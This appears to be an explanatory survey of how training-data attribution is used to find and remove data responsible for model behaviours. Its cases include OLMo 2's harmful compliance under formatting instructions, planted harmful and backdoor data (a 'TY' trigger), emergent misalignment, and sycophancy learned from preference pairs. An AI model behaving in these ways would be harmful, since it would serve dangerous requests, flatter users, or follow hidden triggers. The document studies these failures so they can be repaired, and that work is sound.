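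They then tested removal on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they deleted the 400 training examples with the highest scores, less than 0.5 percent of the data, and retrained the model ten times. The similarity the model assigned to the pair fell by 0.36 on average. Deleting the 400 examples that CLIP placed closest to the pair lowered it by only 0.11.

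Park and colleagues also trained a language model, a small version of mT5 with 300 million parameters, on short texts containing facts. They chose questions that it could answer only after this training. Deleting the texts annotated in the benchmark as stating the relevant facts lowered accuracy on those questions by 12 percent, while deleting the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered it by 34 percent. As with the noisy MNIST digits, the data that mattered most were not the data a human would have picked out. This may be because the model combined facts from several texts or learned a pattern from the wording. For example, a text saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help the model produce the right word for a person from Korea.

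Later work on language models, such as Ilyas and Engstrom's test of TRAK on Gemma-2B, has been less encouraging. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that randomness in training makes the results of retraining noisy, so a method that agrees with them may not be better at finding the responsible text. It also reports that redundant and distracting text lowers attribution performance. The image experiments could average over many retrained models, which is much harder with large language models because retraining them takes far more compute.

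### Raising accuracy for the worst-served group

A classifier can be accurate on average and still perform poorly on a particular group of people. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used TRAK scores to repair such failures. In one of their datasets, CelebA-Age, the task is to classify faces as young or old. They selected the training photos so that young women and old men outnumbered old women and young men by four to one. A model trained on these photos was only 56.7 percent accurate on the group it classified worst.

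Their method needs a small validation set that records which group each photo belongs to. It scores training photo i as

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g)

where both sums run over the groups g, τ(g)ᵢ is the photo's average TRAK score for the validation photos in group g, and ℓ_g is the model's loss on that group. Groups with a higher loss therefore count for more. Jain and colleagues delete every photo with a negative score and retrain. On CelebA-Age this simple rule deleted slightly more than the best number.

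The usual remedy is to delete photos at random from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size. This required deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 photos and raised accuracy on the worst group to 68.5 percent. Jain and colleagues reached 75.6 percent by deleting between 10,000 and 12,500. The results were even better on two other image datasets, CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people in the training photos are women. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually indicates which kind of bird is shown.

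| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average of groups, before | Average of groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 81.1% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 90.0% | 82.6% | 91.1% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 83.4% | 91.5% |

The averages give each group equal weight, so a large gain in one group can hide losses in the others. On CelebA-Age, the worst group's improvement alone would have raised the average of the four groups by 4.7 points, but the average rose by only 3.1. The other three groups must therefore have lost about two points on average.

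On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Jain and colleagues also reported accuracy over all 1,000 classes. They targeted one bias at a time in four classes. For strawberries that aren't on a plate, for instance, accuracy rose from 35.6 to 51.9 percent. Overall accuracy started at 63.97 percent and never fell by more than 0.27 points. The improvements are less certain because each class had only 50 test images.

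Many of the worst-scoring CelebA-Age photos had the wrong label, often because somebody had mistaken platinum blond hair for grey. Jain and colleagues tried turning this pattern into a rule a person could follow by deleting five whole categories, such as "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 68.4 percent, well short of the 75.6 percent they got by choosing photos individually.

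They also applied the method to text, using the MultiNLI sentence pairs. A model trained on these pairs can learn to treat words like "not" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other, because contradictory pairs in the training data often contain such words. Deleting the examples with negative scores raised accuracy on the worst group from 67.2 to about 76 percent.

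## When has removing attributed data repaired a language model?

The best-documented repair is of OLMo 2, which refuses harmful requests but sometimes answers them when the user adds a formatting instruction. This failure arose from ordinary preference training and was not planted deliberately. Xiao and Aranguri retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 40 altered versions of the preference data, so their results show in unusual detail what removal can do.

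### How the failure came to light

In their paper, Xiao and Aranguri credit the discovery to clustering, but in their web article they write that they first noticed the failure in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real user prompts, because the harmful requests there had a very specific format.

For the clustering, Xiao and Aranguri took random samples of user prompts and preference pairs. For each prompt, they recorded how the model's answer changed during preference training, as a direction in the model's activations. For each pair, they recorded the direction from the rejected answer to the accepted one. They then made a grid of the cosine similarities between every prompt's direction and every pair's direction, and used a standard clustering method to reorder the rows and columns so that similar ones were side by side.

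One block linked prompts whose answers had gained bold headings to preference pairs that rewarded bold headings. After preference training, the model used about six times as many bold markers per answer. Another block linked short greetings to pairs that rewarded longer replies, and the model's replies to greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34 after training. Another contained harmful requests that the model used to refuse and pairs that rewarded compliance.

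Only some of the requests in that block came with formatting instructions. So the clustering showed that preference training had made the model more compliant, but somebody still had to work out what triggered the failure. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would find it again.

When applied to Olmo 3 7B, the procedure identified harmful role-play. On those prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3 percent before preference training to 70.0 percent after it. The rise was confirmed, but repairs were tested only on OLMo 2.

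### Turning the failure into a direction

To score the pairs, Xiao and Aranguri needed clean examples of the failure. They had Grok, xAI's language model, write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 answers to each request, with and without a formatting instruction, from the copies of OLMo 2 saved before and after preference training. They kept the 150 requests for which the earlier copy never gave a harmful answer and the later copy gave one only when the instruction was present.

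For each of these requests p, they took a harmful answer r₁ from the later copy and a harmless answer r₀ from the earlier one. They fed both answers to the earlier copy and averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, written ā below. The behaviour vector is

v = average over the 150 requests of [ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)]

and the score of a preference pair d, with prompt q, accepted answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, is

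score(d) = cos(v, ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻))

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Preference training pushes the model towards r⁺ and away from r⁻, so a high score means the pair pushes the model roughly towards the failure. The scores formed a bell curve around zero, from −0.63 to 0.59, with no natural cut-off.

Xiao and Aranguri took the activations from layer 20, which they chose after testing the effect of adding the behaviour vector to the earlier copy's activations at different layers. At layer 20, adding twice the vector raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 29 percent on requests with a formatting instruction, and had little effect on requests without one. Adding the vector can therefore produce the failure, but only retraining can show whether the pairs that resemble the vector caused it.

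### Pairs that rewarded compliance

In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complies with an offensive request and the rejected answer refuses it. The request in the top-ranked pair is for a comic trading card showing a real American football player in a humiliating scene. Many of these requests also give detailed instructions about tone and format, which may be why a formatting instruction later made the model more likely to comply.

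When some of the 20 source models complied with a request and others refused, the label depended on which kind of answer GPT-4o graded higher, so it seems that nobody decided to reward compliance. Xiao and Aranguri call the resulting pairs mislabelled but don't investigate why compliant answers got higher grades. A grading rubric that gives credit for following instructions could easily have favoured them.

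The labels were also inconsistent, so preference training pushed the model both to fulfill and to refuse similar requests. When a user asked for a medieval insult for Tobi, the accepted answer was an insult. In the lowest-ranked pair that Xiao and Aranguri list, the request was for exaggerated insults in a fantasy setting, and the accepted answer was a refusal.

### Deleting the pairs and switching their labels

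Xiao and Aranguri tested each retrained model on 120 real user prompts, with 100 answers per prompt. GPT-5-mini rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and answers rated above 50 counted as harmful. These classifications matched a human annotator's on 90.6 percent of 500 answers.

Retraining on the unchanged data gave a harmful-response rate of 7.63 percent. The table shows the rates, in percent, after removing pairs or switching their labels.

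| How the pairs were chosen | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent of the data, lowered the rate to 2.86 percent, and switching their labels lowered it to 1.66 percent. The random controls also lowered the rate, to 6.67 percent for removal and 4.96 percent for switching. Compared with those controls, the probe's choice of pairs reduced the rate by 57 percent for removal and 67 percent for switching. Xiao and Aranguri report reductions of 63 and 78 percent because they compare with the baseline. In percentage points,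 the probe's choice of pairs helped slightly more with removal (3.8 points) than with switching (3.3 points).

Random switching probably helps because it weakens preference training as a whole. The 30,000 randomly switched labels contradict the rest of the data, so the model ends up closer to the copy saved before preference training, which almost never gives harmful answers. The maths scores fit this explanation. Preference training normally raises the GSM8K score from 53.8 to 72.5 percent, but with the switched labels it raised the score to only 68.5 percent.

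The random controls also show roughly how noisy the results are. Deleting 12,000 random pairs made the failure slightly worse than the baseline, at 8.18 percent, while deleting 30,000 made it slightly better. Xiao and Aranguri's 95 percent confidence intervals extend at most half a point either way, but they come from resampling the test prompts and don't capture differences between training runs. Two otherwise identical runs might easily differ by a point. The gap between 2.86 and 6.67 percent is too large to dismiss as noise, but the gaps between the three methods at 12,000 removals could be noise.

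No method was best at every number of removals. The LLM judge had the lowest rate at 3,000 removals and LESS had the lowest at 12,000, but at 30,000 LESS did little better than chance. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure how sensitive the model is to small changes, and that this measure becomes unreliable for pairs less similar to the failure.

That explanation does not easily fit the label-switching results. If the failure rate rose from 3.10 to 5.78 percent because many of the 18,000 extra pairs that LESS selected were teaching the model to refuse, switching the labels on those pairs should have made it even worse. Yet switching all 30,000 gave 2.51 percent, one of the best results in the table. The general weakening from label switching could explain part of the difference, and chance may too. LESS is also an approximation, because it takes its gradients from a small set of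 added weights (a technique called LoRA), which Xiao and Aranguri trained on 5 percent of the data, as in the original method.

Switching a small number of pairs did little with any method. Xiao and Aranguri think a minimum number of corrected pairs may be needed to outweigh the remaining bad ones. The pattern is clearest for the probe, whose rate hardly moved between 3,000 and 12,000 switches and then fell to 1.66 percent at the largest size. With only three sizes and so much noise, it is hard to tell whether there is a threshold.

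### Dropping the source models

The lowest rate came from removing whole sources of data. For each of the 20 models that wrote answers, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its accepted answers appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then deleted every pair containing an answer by any of the four models with the largest shares, and retrained.

Each ranking method picked a different set of four models. The best selection came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 individual behaviour vectors and takes the highest similarity. It picked GPT-4o, Gemma-2-27B and two versions of InternLM-2.5. Removing them cut the harmful-response rate to 1.17 percent, about 85 percent below the baseline. The other selections gave rates between 2.33 and 3.28 percent.

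It is difficult to say how much of this improvement came from choosing the right models, because the experiment had no random control. The four models had written 92,622 of the accepted answers, about a quarter of the total. If the rejected answers were spread evenly over the 20 models, deleting every pair with an answer from any of the four would remove about 40 percent of the data. The rankings that picked more prolific models also gave lower harmful-response rates:

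| Ranking that picked the four models | Accepted answers they wrote | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Probe variant | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 49,159 | 3.28% |
| LLM judge | 32,099 | 3.03% |

Even so, the lower rate probably isn't just an effect of less training. If preference training had less effect overall, the GSM8K score should have fallen towards the earlier copy's 53.8 percent, but it was 74.2 percent.

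The four models in the best selection were only moderately over-represented among the top 3,000 pairs. About 0.8 percent of all pairs were in the top 3,000, compared with 1.87 percent of those with accepted answers from InternLM-2.5-20B, the most over-represented model in the probe's ranking. The four models supplied the accepted answers for only 38 percent of the top 3,000 pairs in the ranking that picked them, so most of the pairs that looked responsible had accepted answers from other models.

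The same ranking was also worse than the ordinary probe at selecting individual pairs. Removing its top 30,000 pairs left a rate of 4.52 percent, compared with 2.86 percent for the probe. One possible reason is that these models' answers taught compliance through many pairs with unremarkable scores, and deleting the whole source removed those pairs too. A random control of the same size would help test this.

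### Side effects and limits of the OLMo 2 repair

Removing pairs did little measurable damage. With the probe's 30,000 pairs removed, the model scored 72.9 percent on GSM8K and 71.7 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 72.5 and 70.9 at baseline. It wrongly refused 9.2 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 6.8, but random removal also raised the rate, to 8.8. All 24 changes in the main comparison, including the random ones, raised over-refusal, so the baseline rate may have been slightly low by chance.

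Switching 30,000 labels more clearly harmed the model, lowering its GSM8K score to 68.2 percent and raising over-refusal to 11.2 percent. Switching labels at random gave nearly the same results (68.5 and 10.8), so the damage seems to come from how many labels were switched, not which ones.

Xiao and Aranguri studied only one harmful behaviour in one model family, and they name this as their main limitation. Few developers publish the preference data and intermediate checkpoints that such an experiment needs. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has the same failure more often, with 25 percent of its answers harmful when a formatting instruction is present, but Xiao and Aranguri report repairs only for the 7-billion-parameter model.

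The test prompts were also narrow, since all 120 share the format in which the failure was first noticed. Xiao and Aranguri saw the same general trends when they tried two randomly chosen formatting instructions per prompt, but on only 10 prompts.

### Finding planted data

Xiao and Aranguri had no list of responsible pairs to check their ranking against. Researchers who plant bad examples can, without retraining the model, count how many of those examples a method finds. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) evaluated their method, representation gradient tracing, this way in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*.

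They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,750 ordinary instructions and 250 harmful examples. For each example they joined two vectors: the activations at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. The activations represent the request, and the gradient gives the direction of change in activations that would make the training answer more likely. The attribution score is the cosine similarity between the joined vector for a training example and the one for a harmful answer.

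Depending on the model, 97 to 99 percent of the 250 highest-scoring examples were planted, compared with 24 to 29 percent for LESS. The method did just as well in a backdoor test, where the planted prompts began with the letters "TY" and their answers had an altered sentiment. It could also highlight the responsible words in the training text, such as "Na" when the planted data taught a model that this was the chemical symbol for silver.

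These are detection results and don't measure a repair. Retraining would probably repair the models, though, because deleting nearly all the planted examples would leave an almost clean dataset. The same models gave harmful answers 0.5 to 11.4 percent of the time after training on clean data, compared with at least 99 percent after training on the mixture.

This search was probably easy, though, because the harmful examples were mixed with general instructions and so differed from the rest of the data in subject as well as in effect. A real dataset is likely to also contain safe refusals of harmful requests, which caused problems for the attribution methods that Jiao and colleagues tested.

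### Retraining after the planted data are gone

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, included such refusals, and they did retrain. They started with 41,573 ordinary conversations and added harmful requests from one of two datasets, ToxicChat or XSTest-Response. Most of the added requests came with a safe answer, but 97 from ToxicChat and 65 from XSTest-Response came with an unsafe one, which is about 0.2 percent of the training data. (The paper puts it below 0.025 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

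Their score is the cosine similarity between gradients. At first they computed it for the model's own harmful answers, but this worked badly because most words in a long harmful answer are ordinary and mask the signal from the few unsafe ones. So they used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to flag suspicious training examples, checked these by hand, and searched for training data similar to the confirmed ones. The method therefore extends a list of known bad examples, which is easier than starting from the failure alone.

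They deleted the 100 highest-scoring examples and retrained two models. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Test requests | With the planted data | After removing 100 examples | Ordinary conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ToxicChat | 93.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | XSTest-Response | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ToxicChat | 90.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
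| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest-Response | 100% | 15% | 70% |

The repairs worked much better on XSTest-Response, where the 100 deleted examples included more than 80 percent of the planted ones, than on ToxicChat, where they included only about half. The test sets had only 30 requests for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response, and Llama-3's improvement on ToxicChat was a difference of two requests.

Gemma-2 was safer after the repair than after training on ordinary conversations alone. This makes sense because the repaired dataset still contained most of the added refusals, which the ordinary conversations lacked.

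Pan and colleagues argue that attribution not only detects bad data but also picks out the examples that most affect the model. Their best evidence is a comparison with Llama-Guard. For Llama-3 on XSTest-Response, each method's top 100 contained 57 planted examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 5 percent of requests after the attribution method's selection was removed, but to 50 percent after Llama-Guard's was removed, the same rate as before any removal.

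Another result in the same test makes this less convincing. OpenAI's moderation tool found only 19 planted examples, compared with Llama-Guard's 57, yet removing the moderation tool's selection halved the rate to 25 percent. Twenty test requests are too few to tell whether those 19 examples mattered far more than most of the 57 or retraining varies enough to produce such reversals by chance.

Pan and colleagues also planted 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 biographies from which a model had to predict a person's job. They measured bias as the difference between how often the model recognised male and female physicians as physicians. Removing the 100 top-ranked examples reduced this gap from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma-2, the same as in a model trained on unbiased data. For Llama-3, the gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, although 61 of the removed examples were planted. Removing 100 examples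 chosen by a text-similarity tool made the bias worse, raising Llama-3's gap to 0.28.

In one setting, Jiao and colleagues removed only 30 examples. Retraining without the 30 that LESS ranked highest improved safety more than retraining without 30 chosen by Wildguard, a safety classifier.

### Tracing a trait

A harmful answer to a harmful request is fairly easy to match to similar training examples. Matching is harder with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. The bad behavior can look little like the data that caused it.

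Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a paper led by the safety research group FAR.AI, changed the influence function to deal with this. An ordinary influence function estimates how a training example affects the probability of particular words. Kowal and colleagues instead estimate its effect on an activation. If v is a direction that represents a trait such as "evil", and a(x) is the model's activations on a test case x, then the score of a training example z is, up to its sign,

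∇⟨v, a(x)⟩ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ⟨v, a(x)⟩ is how strongly the activations point in the direction v. The rest is the usual formula.

In one of Kowal and colleagues' test cases, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy. When they grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions traced this answer to legal terms, tax relief and cooking, apparently because of the asides. The new score traced it to topics such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

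They tested the scores by retraining, using datasets of extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems, each mixed with an equal share of harmless examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on these mixtures, deleted examples according to their scores, fine-tuned again, and had an LLM judge rate the models from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

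Deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in the models that had it. For evil in Qwen2.5, deletion worked better with the new score than with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Kowal and colleagues also trained models on only the top-ranked 10 to 20 percent of examples, which could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset did. With insecure code, the model's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and around 10 after training on the selected examples, according to their summary for FAR.AI.

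For insecure code, the reverse experiment is the stronger evidence, because a score of 1 leaves hardly any failure to repair. Training on a small group of the bad examples could produce a failure that was barely visible after training on the whole set, so some of the examples were more harmful than others.

Kowal and colleagues also show how their score relates to cheaper ones. If H and the terms linking activations to parameters become identity matrices, which is a drastic simplification, the score reduces to roughly

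vᵀ[a(training answer) − a(the model's own answer)]

This is called projection difference, and it closely resembles Xiao and Aranguri's score, which compares an accepted answer with a rejected one. The "vector filter" leaves out the model's own answer and is about 20 times faster than the full calculation.

These shortcuts worked about as well as influence functions, and sometimes better, when the bad data was close to the behaviour being tested, as with medical advice and opinions. On the maths dataset, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples. One wrong answer in that dataset doubles a number where the problem says to halve it, and there is no obvious reason for its activations to look evil. Influence functions can still connect such an example to the trait, because they estimate how training on it would change the model.

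These datasets make repair easier than it would be in practice. Half of the examples are bad, so an example picked at random would be bad half the time. The failure came from a short fine-tuning run, and the researchers knew in advance that its data was the cause.

Kowal and colleagues also tried real data, a collection of human-written assistant conversations called OASST1, of which 2 to 3 percent is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained only on the 5 percent that the vector filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 on MTBench, but its evil score was 0.8.

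This is a good result for very little computation, but deleting 95 percent of the data is not a targeted repair. Kowal and colleagues found that evil scores generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement probably came from training on less. The failure was also small to begin with, at about 2 points out of 100.

### How much of the data was responsible

The successful repairs all addressed a narrow failure with an identifiable source. The planted experiments were designed that way. In OLMo 2, a large part of the failure also had a concentrated source. Removing the 3,000 pairs that the LLM judge ranked highest, 0.8 percent of the data, left a harmful-response rate of 3.48 percent, compared with 6.78 percent after random removal. The judge rated only how toxic the answers were, so a careful human reader could probably have found many of the same pairs.

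The rest of the failure came from more scattered data. Removing another 27,000 of the judge's pairs brought no further improvement, and more than a third of the harmful answers remained even after the probe's 30,000 pairs were removed. The copy of the model saved before preference training gave almost no harmful answers, so the model must have learned to give the remaining ones from the other 348,000 pairs.

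Some behaviours may come from examples scattered across the training data. Rosser and Lee found no comparable improvement when they deleted the top-ranked tenth of a sample of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. OLMo 2's increased use of bold headings would be a useful comparison, because it comes from the same preference data as the harmful compliance and probably from many more pairs. Xiao and Aranguri didn't try to remove this behaviour, because each test requires a full run of preference training and they preferred to study one behaviour thoroughly.

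## Why does removing the top-ranked data sometimes change nothing?

The OLMo 2 repair edited preference pairs, and Xiao and Aranguri left open whether their attribution method would also work on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. In mid-2026, Rosser and Lee tested that method and three others on Olmo 3. They expected that deleting the 5 or 10 percent of examples ranked most responsible for a behaviour would remove it. For most of the behaviours they studied, deleting those examples worked no better than deleting the same number at random.

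### Seven behaviours in a cheap copy of Olmo 3

Repeating Olmo 3's full SFT stage for every deletion would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee used a shorter version they call a "speed run". They fine-tuned the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample that kept the proportions of the different kinds of data. They also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The resulting model behaved more or less like an assistant. After the speed run, 98 percent of its responses had a single clean break between the reasoning and the answer, up from 35 percent before.

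They then picked seven behaviours that were stronger after SFT than before it:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- giving answers that favour the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

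Some of these behaviours are hardly failures, but a developer might want to change any of them. For each one, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

The four kinds of attribution were EK-FAC, a probe, an LLM judge and a method based on how activations change during training. The last compares the model's activations before and after SFT, both on questions that bring out the behaviour and on each training example. An example gets a high score if its activations shifted in the same direction as those for the questions.

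For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee deleted the 10 percent of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained from the mid-trained model and repeated the test. They did the same with the top 25 percent, and compared each result with that of a model retrained after deleting the same number of randomly chosen examples.

### What the deletions changed

Refusal was the only behaviour that clearly responded to deletion, and the probe and the LLM judge worked best on it. For the other behaviours, deleting the top 10 percent did no better than random deletion, and deleting 25 percent did little more.

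In one apparent exception, the model cited ethical frameworks much less after the data selected by the probe was deleted. But it also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so the retraining seems to have failed to produce a proper assistant. Anyone who had measured only how often the model cited ethical frameworks would have counted this as a repair.

Rosser and Lee also deleted progressively more of the examples that the LLM judge ranked highest for the habit of presenting both sides. The habit weakened, but it weakened just as much when they deleted examples at random. The effect apparently came from reducing the amount of training data rather than from the choice of examples.

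Only about 50 of the 25,000 training examples contain anything like the phrase "your feelings are valid". Deleting 10 percent of the data removed 2,500 examples, yet the model went on validating feelings as often as before.

Removing every bold marker from the training data also didn't make bold text less common in the model's answers. If this result is right, a bad ranking can't be the reason, because the test didn't rank the data.

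### A test with a known cause

Rosser and Lee ran a positive control to check that their methods could find responsible data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture produces emergent misalignment, while training on the ordinary conversations alone does not. They used each method to select half of the 12,000 examples for deletion, then retrained without those examples and had GPT-4o judge 100 answers to each of eight questions.

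| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to delete | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples, and deleting its selection removed the misalignment completely. The probe did almost as well. Kowal and colleagues likewise reduced emergent misalignment by deleting data in every mixture they tried. So faulty methods can't fully explain the failures with Olmo 3's ordinary SFT data. The success with refusal is further evidence, since it came from the same 25,000 examples as the failures.

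The control was still easier than the real task, because half of the data was bad and a careful reader could have recognised most of that half as bad advice. Rosser and Lee also deleted half of the data, rather than a tenth or a quarter. A judge that does well here could still miss examples whose effect isn't apparent from their text.

The control is also weaker evidence that EK-FAC works. EK-FAC beat random deletion by less than two points on 800 answers, which could be chance, so its failure on the other behaviours tells us little. The setup may partly explain the weak result. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) used EK-FAC on a similar half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice. EK-FAC was worse than a safety classifier at telling the two apart, but deleting the data it selected changed the misalignment rate at least as much as deleting the classifier's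 selection. That study computed the gradient from misaligned and aligned answers with opposite signs, so that anything common to both, such as being in English, would cancel out.

### Behaviour the model already had

Rosser and Lee think that the model learned most of the seven behaviours in mid-training, before SFT. On their account, mid-training gave the model one or more assistant characters with these habits, and SFT only made it play such a character more consistently. Almost any set of assistant examples would elicit the behaviours, so it makes no difference which ones somebody deletes.

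This is plausible for Olmo 3 because the assistant-style text in its mid-training data includes Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that Ai2 also used to build the SFT data.

The best evidence comes from training on a single subject. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems only, and separately on reasoning and science problems only. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, which have no obvious connection to coding. The tendencies to use bold type and validate feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample.

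Refusal did not increase after this narrow training. Rosser and Lee then added the quarter of the SFT sample that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal, and the model began to refuse. It refused more than the model trained on everything except the top 10 percent. Since adding top-ranked data produced refusal and deleting it reduced refusal, the model probably learned to refuse from particular examples.

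The difference between the two models may also have been partly an artifact. The mid-trained model often loses track of the question before answering it, and a model that doesn't answer can't validate anyone's feelings. Only 14.5 percent of its responses got a positive score for being usable assistant answers, compared with 49 percent after the speed run and 98 percent for the published Olmo 3 Think model.

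Rosser and Lee tried to correct for this in two ways. They started the model's reasoning with "Okay, ", which is how it often begins, and they separately compared only the usable answers. Both changes made the mid-trained model look more like the fine-tuned one. The difference disappeared for some behaviours but remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal. The "Okay, " opening had no effect on refusal.

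They also took answers in which the published model showed a behaviour, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had both that model and the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model could continue in the same way for most behaviours, but not for refusal or validating feelings. This test may exaggerate how much the mid-trained model had already learned, because the first half of an answer can lead naturally to the behaviour.

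If mid-training supplied the assistant character, deletion should work better on a model that skipped mid-training. Rosser and Lee repeated some experiments starting from the pretrained model, which gave usable assistant answers only 0.6 percent of the time. It needed four times as much training to become coherent, and it showed mostly the same behaviours. Training on a single subject reproduced those behaviours less well than it had with the mid-trained model, as the explanation predicts. Deletion also worked somewhat better, especially when they removed the 10 percent of the data ranked highest for validating feelings.

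But the improvement was modest, and models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants too, so part of the improvement may come from weaker training overall. Rosser and Lee say that confirming their explanation would take further work. Their explanation also doesn't cover validating feelings. Their tests suggest SFT did teach this behaviour, even though deleting 10 percent of the sample had no effect on it.

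### A weak signal in every example

Rosser and Lee's second possible explanation is that SFT does teach the behaviour, but each of a great many examples contributes only a little. The clearest case comes from preference training, where Olmo 3 learns sycophantic agreement from pairs that contain no examples of it.

Blank and colleagues built a probe for sycophancy with the method that had worked on OLMo 2, and settled on the same layer of the network. Deleting the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs, out of about 260,000, did not reduce sycophancy. On OLMo 2, deleting 30,000 pairs had removed more than half of the harmful compliance.

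Two Qwen models wrote half of the data, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers in that half almost eliminated this behaviour. Both versions of the data contain the same text, so the difference must come from which answers the training rewarded. This makes it hard to argue that the training only elicited the behaviour.

The cause seems to be a slight difference between the two models that wrote the answers, which are called teachers. Blank and colleagues regenerated the answers with different teachers and trained 15 new models, each on a different pair of teachers. They compared each new model's sycophancy rate with

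ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the accepted answers and s_R is that of the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. This quantity explained 76 percent of the variation between the new models. In Ai2's original data, the first teacher was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the second. Preference training rewards whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, and that apparently includes traces of a teacher's character that no reader would notice. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers alone produced less than half of the increase.

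Blank and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to check whether the accepted answers were more agreeable than the rejected ones. Across all the pairs, it found agreement with the user's position in 5.9 percent of the accepted answers and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the accepted one 10.6 percent of the time. A person reading the pairs one by one would conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

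Training on a random 75,000 pairs from the Qwen half reproduced all of the model's sycophancy. Blank and colleagues infer that over 70 percent of the dataset could be deleted without affecting the sycophancy, though this presumably depends on which pairs are left. They also tried another method, which selects pairs that would push a model towards following a sycophantic instruction. Models trained on its top 25,000 pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than models trained on a random 25,000. If nearly every pair contributes about equally, a ranking cannot identify a small group responsible for the sycophancy.

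Deletion can also fail when the signal in each example is strong. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples, all of them bad career advice, and 45 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting a random 20 percent of the examples made almost no difference, and deleting the 20 percent that EK-FAC ranked as most influential only lowered the rate to 40 percent.

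The ranking was still good. Deleting the 20 percent ranked as least influential raised the misalignment rate to almost 55 percent. A model trained on only the most influential tenth was about 20 points more misaligned than one trained on a random tenth, and a model trained on the least influential tenth was about 20 points less misaligned. The problem is that the data is redundant, as with the two mislabelled dog photos. A random 5 percent of the advice, about 300 examples, made the model as misaligned as the full set did, so repairing the model by deletion would require finding nearly all of the advice.

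Deletion may also be a poor way to use a good ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that deleting examples had weak and inconsistent effects on the model's behaviour, while rewriting the answers in those same examples changed it substantially.

### Limits of the Olmo 3 experiment

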